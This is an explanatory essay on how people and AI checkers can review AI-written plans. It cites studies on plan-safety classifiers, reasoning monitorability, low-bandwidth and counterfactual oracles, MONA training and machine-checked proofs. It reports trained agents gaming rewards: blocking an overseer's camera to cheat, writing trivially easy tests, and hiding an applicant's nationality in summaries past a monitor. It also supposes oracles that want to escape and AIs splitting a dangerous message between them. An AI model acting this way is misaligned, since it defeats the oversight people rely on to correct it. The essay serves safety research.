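Claude Code's classifier evaluates single actions, but a model can also evaluate a whole plan before any person reads it. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this for household and workplace robots. The model is given a picture of the room, the instruction and the whole plan, and classifies whether carrying out the plan would be physically dangerous. In one example, the robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove, two steps that would not be alarming on their own.

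The better version of PlanGuard correctly classified about 87% of nearly 2,000 test plans, half of which were unsafe. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both far larger general models, were correct on about 80%. Filters designed to catch harmful text did little better than guessing, because a plan, such as putting napkins by a stove, may be unsafe without containing any harmful words.

PlanGuard's published scores imply that it missed about 12% of the unsafe plans and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. If 1% of a company's plans were unsafe, about 6% of the plans PlanGuard flagged would be unsafe. As with any sorter, a person who read only the flagged plans would never see the unsafe ones it missed.

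The researchers also wrote 100 harder plans. Every step looked safe by itself, but in half of the plans the steps were dangerous in combination. The results on these plans directly test the approach of breaking a plan into steps for review.

| How PlanGuard read the plans | Correct | Unsafe plans missed | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 56% | 40% | 48% |
| The whole plan at once | 67% | 12% | 54% |

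The last two columns follow from the published scores. Reading the whole plan prevented most of the misses, but PlanGuard then rejected more than half of the safe plans. The vaccine plan is of this kind. A company that got so many false alarms might well start ignoring them.

A checker that notices a problem also has to respond in a way that helps. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this on small AI agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A supervising model watched each run and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as paying a refund. The researchers then restarted the agent from that point five times with the supervisor's action and five times with the agent's original action, and compared how often it completed the task.

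Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure. Each of the five supervisors intervened in nearly all of those, and in one to eight of the 25 that were going well. But their interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the supervisor.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest at correcting the agent during a run, adding 31 points. When it read the same runs afterwards, knowing that they had failed, its corrections added 45 points. During a run, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. It was the only one of the four models tested both ways to show a clear difference. Thirteen models tried to repair the 62 failures afterwards, and there were five that none of them could repair.

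These agents' mistakes were unintentional, and the supervisors could change only one action. Even so, a reviewer's assistant is in a similar position to the live supervisors, because nobody tells it whether a plan is bad. Tests that ask a model to find the flaw in a faulty plan will probably overstate how well it would do in real reviews.

### When planner and checker make the same mistake

Suppose the AI wrote step 3 on the false assumption that the sensors had their own mobile connection. A checker trained on the same texts may make the same error, and another copy of the same model very probably will. The checker would then approve the plan without any intention to deceive.

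The more often a human reviewer and an AI assistant miss the same unsafe content, the less the second check adds, as with two human reviewers. A company can't work out how often they miss the same content from their separate miss rates.

Carro and colleagues found signs of such overlap among AI judges to whom they had given true or false beliefs in advance. When all the judges were copies of one model, increasing the panel from three to seven did not reliably help, and discussion slightly lowered accuracy, though that may have been chance. In seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

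PlanGuard could have inherited mistakes in a similar way. Its training labels came from a vote among three AI models. Human experts relabelled 1% of the training plans and agreed with the vote 96% of the time, but PlanGuard could still have learned mistakes that all three models shared. Experts did review all the plans in the main test.

An assistant can also make people's mistakes more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, and nobody knows which ratings were better. But if everyone reads the same critique first, a second reviewer adds less than she seems to. Reviewers could guard against this with little effort by writing down their own verdicts before they see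 the critique.

### Reading the planner's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A checker that reads the planner's reasoning might find information the plan leaves out, such as a note that the alarms would fail at night. Monitorability is how well a reader of this reasoning can tell what the system is doing and why. High monitorability would partly make up for shared mistakes, because the checker could find in the reasoning what it would otherwise have to work out independently.

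However, the written reasoning may leave out things that affected the answer. A model can also do some of the work in its internal activations, and reviewers then face the problem of drawing out hidden knowledge again. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

A drop in monitorability makes a clean report less reassuring. Suppose 1% of plans are unsafe and a checker that reads the planner's reasoning catches 80% of them. A plan that the checker doesn't flag then has about a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. If a new planner's reasoning reveals less and the checker catches only 40%, the chance rises to about 0.6%. The pharmacist would see the same green tick in both cases. A company would therefore have to retest its checker with every new planner, even if the checker hadn't changed.

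### What the reviewer still adds

In an earlier experiment with language models, people working with a model answered questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer did worse. They suggest that many participants used their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That is a good strategy, but it helps less as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

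A review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern holds for screening plans, adding a human reviewer could make a very good AI checker's verdicts less accurate.

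People and AI reviewers notice different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Among committee members who answered, 47% agreed that the AI's review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. These are opinions rather than counts of errors, but they suggest that using only one kind of reviewer would miss some problems.

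Some of what the pharmacist knows isn't in any text a model could have read. She may know that the cleaners unplug things, or that the supplier who promises delivery in a day usually takes three. She also has to decide whether saving a guard's wages is worth a small risk to patients, and whether the AI should be able to order stock without asking. A model can predict how she would answer these questions, but only she has the authority to decide them, and she can refuse the plan even if she loses the argument.

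But she will mostly be trusting her assistant on factual questions about a plan she doesn't understand. This can still be a large improvement. Suppose she misses 20% of unsafe plans alone, and her assistant catches 90% of them and always persuades her. If she stays as careful as before when it finds nothing, she will miss only 2% overall. If she relaxes and catches only 10% of the plans it misses, she will miss 9%. That is less than half her original miss rate, but the assistant now accounts for nearly all the unsafe plans she catches.

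An assistant is easier to test than a person. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 unsafe plans, which many copies of a model could read in a day. But somebody has to write those plans and know that they are unsafe. People can write such plans about alarms that fail at night, but nobody in 1930 could have written them about the refrigerator gases. An assistant that passed every test people could write then might still have approved the gases.

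## Can plans be written in a form that people can check?

A pharmacist who can't follow a plan can send it back and ask for one she can follow. Developers can do something similar in advance by restricting what a planner may write, or what it learns to write. Any such restriction makes review easier by ruling out some plans, usually including some good ones.

### Choosing from a list

The tightest restriction lets the AI only pick from a list that people wrote. Suppose the pharmacy chain's staff draft 32 ways of storing vaccines. The chief pharmacist reads them all, deletes any she dislikes, and then asks the AI which of the rest would waste the fewest doses. The AI replies with the number of the option it picks.

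Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use the term "low-bandwidth oracle" for an AI that can only answer by choosing from a list. They assume the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape its confinement and knows at least one message that would get people to release it. The oracle is still safe if no such message is on the list. A choice among 32 options carries five bits of information, about as much as a single letter of the alphabet.

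The list helps the pharmacist because she reviews every draft before the AI chooses one. Suppose 1% of drafts are unsafe and she misses 20% of those, independently. An AI that always picked an unsafe draft when one survived her review would succeed about 6% of the time with a list of 32 drafts and about 86% of the time with a list of 1,000, so the protection depends on keeping the list short.

The drawback is that the AI can't suggest anything people haven't already thought of. It can help a chain choose between storage plans or a company choose between suppliers, but it can't design a new drug or produce the very rare plans that Yudkowsky had in mind.

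Somebody also has to be able to measure how good the choice was, because the AI's reward depends on it. If the AI chooses which of n companies' shares will do best next week, and its choice comes r-th, the reward can be (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. A choice between research projects is harder to reward, because nobody sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the AI's choice along with a project picked at random, and rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does.

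Some questions are unsuitable because the answer changes the outcome. For example, if investors buy whatever shares the AI names, it can name a share that was unlikely to rise and thereby make it likely to rise.

Asking many questions can also undo the protection. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes ten bits. They could ask one AI for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two AIs could each supply a harmless-looking part of a dangerous message. A single AI could do the same over several questions if its reward depended on all the answers together. People therefore have to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question.

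Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a counterfactual oracle, which can give long answers but gains nothing by influencing its reader. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone and later rewards the AI for how well it matched what happened. When people do see the answer, the AI gets no reward, so it answers as if nobody will read what it writes.

One experiment trained a small program to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a forecast changed the profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 with no published forecast made 7.8 if the program published a forecast of 6. The program learned to forecast almost perfectly what the profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts, so the forecasts it published stayed wrong.

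This design suits forecasts better than plans, because people can't carry out a plan they haven't seen. It could be used to forecast whether a treatment will work, but only if people test the treatment in the cases where the forecast stays hidden.

### Steps that an overseer can foresee

Developers can also change what training rewards, without restricting what the planner writes. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high scores. An early action ordinarily gets credit for all the scores that follow. If a bakery's AI assistant opens a second bank account in January and this raises profits in June, training will reinforce opening the account, even if the owner never understood what the account was for.

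Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action gets credit for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, but not for what actually happens later. In symbols, ordinary training looks for the action that maximises

r(now) + expected future rewards,

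while MONA looks for the one that maximises

r(now) + approval.

The reward for the January step would then depend only on what the owner thought of it in January. If the step's real benefit depended on something she couldn't foresee, the assistant would have no incentive to learn the step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, giving both the same scores for each step.

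| Task | Learned under ordinary training | Learned under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Very easy tests, and bad programs that passed them | Better programs, though with lower measured scores |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | Summaries that conveyed the nationality without the monitor noticing | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
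| Push one of two boxes into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in both boxes | Push in one box |

The first two tasks used a Google language model and had only two steps each. The third was a simple game on a grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reexamined the data released for a version of the game used to train a neural network. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of games, while the MONA agent never did and played as intended in 99.9%.

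Farquhar and colleagues give no single figure for how much performance MONA loses. It will almost always get a lower measured score than ordinary training, which maximises that score directly. In the loan task, ordinary training got its extra score by using nationality, so giving that up was no loss. But MONA would also make it hard to learn a good strategy that people can't appreciate in advance. Their example is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant.

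The loss may be larger with a realistic overseer. Heath replaced the game's overseer, which had perfect foresight, with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath attributes the result to too little training, since the runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely achieves anything will also rarely cheat, so the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that the learned overseer prevents it.

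MONA also stops working if the overseer bases approval on results. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the outcome of that decision determined the approval. The agent soon went back to conveying nationality. Overseers therefore have to judge a step by whether it seems useful and ignore how similar steps have turned out, even though that would often be their best evidence.

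MONA's most serious limit for written plans is that it only prevents cheating that takes more than one step. If a planner gets one score for a complete plan, the whole plan counts as a single step. MONA would then not discourage a dangerous combination of steps, like the one in the vaccine plan, unless the developers scored each part separately. Even then, the planner could gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise using steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because those can do only limited harm.

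### Reasoning that a weaker reader can follow

Training a model only to get answers right can make its reasoning harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on school mathematics and gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the model got more answers right, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, which were largely unintelligible late in training.

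They then trained a large model alongside a much smaller one that checked its solutions. Over several rounds, the large model practised writing both correct and wrong solutions that the checker would accept, while the checker learned to tell them apart. People became better and faster at judging the solutions that were meant to be correct, although the small model was the only checker used in training. The deliberately wrong solutions also seemed to become harder to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

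The readable model got fewer answers right than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the readable model's score at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution for checking while keeping the same answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. Kim and Lee note that the older method may have done badly partly because its model had no room to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

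The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so the method depends on a checker to reject wrong answers. A translation can also be easy to follow without showing how the solver reached its answer. It helps a reviewer judge whether the answer is right, but it is poor evidence of the solver's goal.

More capable models don't seem to become more readable on their own. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening parts of reasoning written by 12 stronger models and measured how often the small models could then reach the right answer. Across more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the more accurate models tended to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked second to last in helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so a model can be both capable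 and helpful to weaker models. The study didn't test human readers, and text that helps a small model finish a problem may not help a person find a mistake in it.

All of this training needs questions with known answers. People have answer keys for school mathematics, but not for the safety of new plans. Developers would have to hope that a model trained to write checkable mathematics also writes checkable plans. Even if it does, that may not be enough, since every line of the vaccine plan was already easy to read.

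### What a proof settles

Unlike readable reasoning, a machine-checked proof doesn't require a person to follow the argument. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a fairly simple program checks that each step follows from the ones before, however clever or untrustworthy the author is.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts without them line by line and may still miss something, as they did with Kempe's map-colouring proof. A checker like Lean's would have rejected that proof because of the gap in its reasoning.

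People still have to read each formally proved theorem and its definitions, because a flawless proof can establish something weaker than its title suggests. For example, one definition might leave out the difficult cases. This is far less work than reading the proof, since the theorem and definitions may take up a page when the proof takes up a hundred. A proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting or what people will do with it.

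*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. A guarantee of this kind has three parts:

- a safety specification, which defines what must not happen;
- a world model, which describes how the system could affect its surroundings;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can also be a limit on probability, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the specification. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible, but it doesn't have to describe everything.

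For the vaccines, the specification might be that no dose spends more than an hour above eight degrees. The world model would describe the fridges, sensors, network and staff. The verifier would reject the plan if the model correctly showed that the alarms use the office network, but could approve it, with a valid proof, if the model wrongly showed that the sensors had their own mobile connection. The verifier would also approve letting the AI order stock without asking, because the specification covers only temperature.

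Mathematics is the easiest case because a theorem needs no world model. For most plans, with proofs, reviewers check the specification and the world model instead of the plan. This can save a lot of time, because a company could carefully check one description of its cold store and use it for thousands of plans. But a mistake in that description would affect all of them. A world model also can't include dangers that nobody knows about yet, just as one written in 1930 would have missed the danger of the refrigerator gases.

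Proofs suit narrow claims about things people understand well, such as the claim that a program never pays out more than a set amount. A proof that a plan will do no serious harm would need a definition of serious harm and a model of everything the plan might affect, and nobody has written either.

### One stage at a time

Reviewers can approve a plan in stages. The pharmacist could move the vaccines from one shop, watch for a month and then decide about the next. She would find out things she couldn't learn from reading the plan, such as whether the alarms go off at night.

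Suppose a harmful plan has ten stages that each do a tenth of the damage. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing the harm after each stage, she will stop the plan after two stages on average. If her chance is only 10%, the average rises to about six and a half. The main drawback of carrying out a plan in stages is delay, since ten stages with a month of observation after each take ten months.

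*Tools versus agents* objects that people who can stop a plan halfway will end up with plans they don't want to stop until it is too late. Approving plans in stages doesn't remove this problem. If a system ranks plans by their final result, and people abandon any plan that disappoints them early, the highest-ranked plans will start well. Ten good months are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be that the eleventh will also be good.

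One reply is to make every stage reversible, so that people can still stop the plan. If a reviewer has missed a danger in the plan for ten months, it does much less harm if she can undo all that work in a day. But stages that are easy to reverse one by one may be hard to reverse together. If each shop sells its fridge when its vaccines leave, the chain can easily replace one fridge, but it may not be able to replace 12 in the week that the cold store fails. The guard may also have found another job by then. To keep the plan reversible, the chain would have to keep the old fridges running until the end and pay for both systems.

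MONA could also help. If training gave the first stage no credit for how later stages turned out, the planner would have less incentive to make the early stages attractive just to keep the plan going.

Some harms won't show up in an early stage, no matter how long people watch. A single power cut can't spoil the whole chain's stock until every shop has moved its vaccines. Similarly, the owner can learn little about the next year from a month of trouble-free access to the bakery's bank account.

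There is little evidence that current agents can reliably undo their own work. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) found weaker evidence that agents can finish tasks reliably or recover safely from mistakes than that they can act in more places. Many of the tests also took place in settings that researchers could reset, whereas some real mistakes, such as letting a pharmacy's vaccines get warm, can't be undone.

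### From the plan to what the agent does

A plan's effects come from the agent's actions, and the text a reviewer approves describes only some of those actions. Suppose an agent turns an approved plan of ten steps into 500 commands. If it gets each command right 99.9% of the time, independently, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong. Reading the plan more carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake.

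An agent might also depart from the plan. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, partly tested this by giving agents pairs of plans that were identical except for which of two things to look up first. On one set of shop customer-service tasks, a model looked up one particular item 91% of the time when the plan put it first, less than 1% of the time when the plan put the other item first, and 85% of the time with no plan. Even a very small difference in wording could matter. In one pair of hotel plans, the only difference was whether the agent should start with ratings or prices.

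The agents mostly did what the plan said, which is fairly reassuring, but they weren't fully consistent. For one model on one set of tasks, two runs with the same plan began differently 18% of the time.

Without a plan, the agents' actions could depend on trivial details. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of a customer's records, the share of agents that started with a particular record fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. A plan that specified which record to read first almost completely removed this effect. So a choice that an approved plan leaves open may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of a list, which the reviewer probably hasn't seen.

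Following the plan at the start also didn't make the agents clearly more successful. In 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan ranged from 19 points lower to 8 points higher than without one, and on the customer-service tasks the differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues measured the first lookup and the final result, so their experiment doesn't show how often agents take steps that nobody approved.

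A more detailed plan leaves the agent fewer choices, but it takes longer to read. A plan that listed all 500 commands would leave the agent almost none, but few reviewers would finish reading it. It would also fail as soon as something unexpected happened.

People can instead limit what the agent can do, regardless of its plan. Zhu and Cai recommend giving agents more scope only where there is evidence that people can limit the agents' authority, detect failures and recover from them. They also want something other than the agent's own report to confirm success. The bakery owner could open a separate account that holds one month's courier money and can pay only the courier. She could then approve the fourth step of her assistant's plan after all, because she could lose no more than a month's courier bill, however the assistant behaved.
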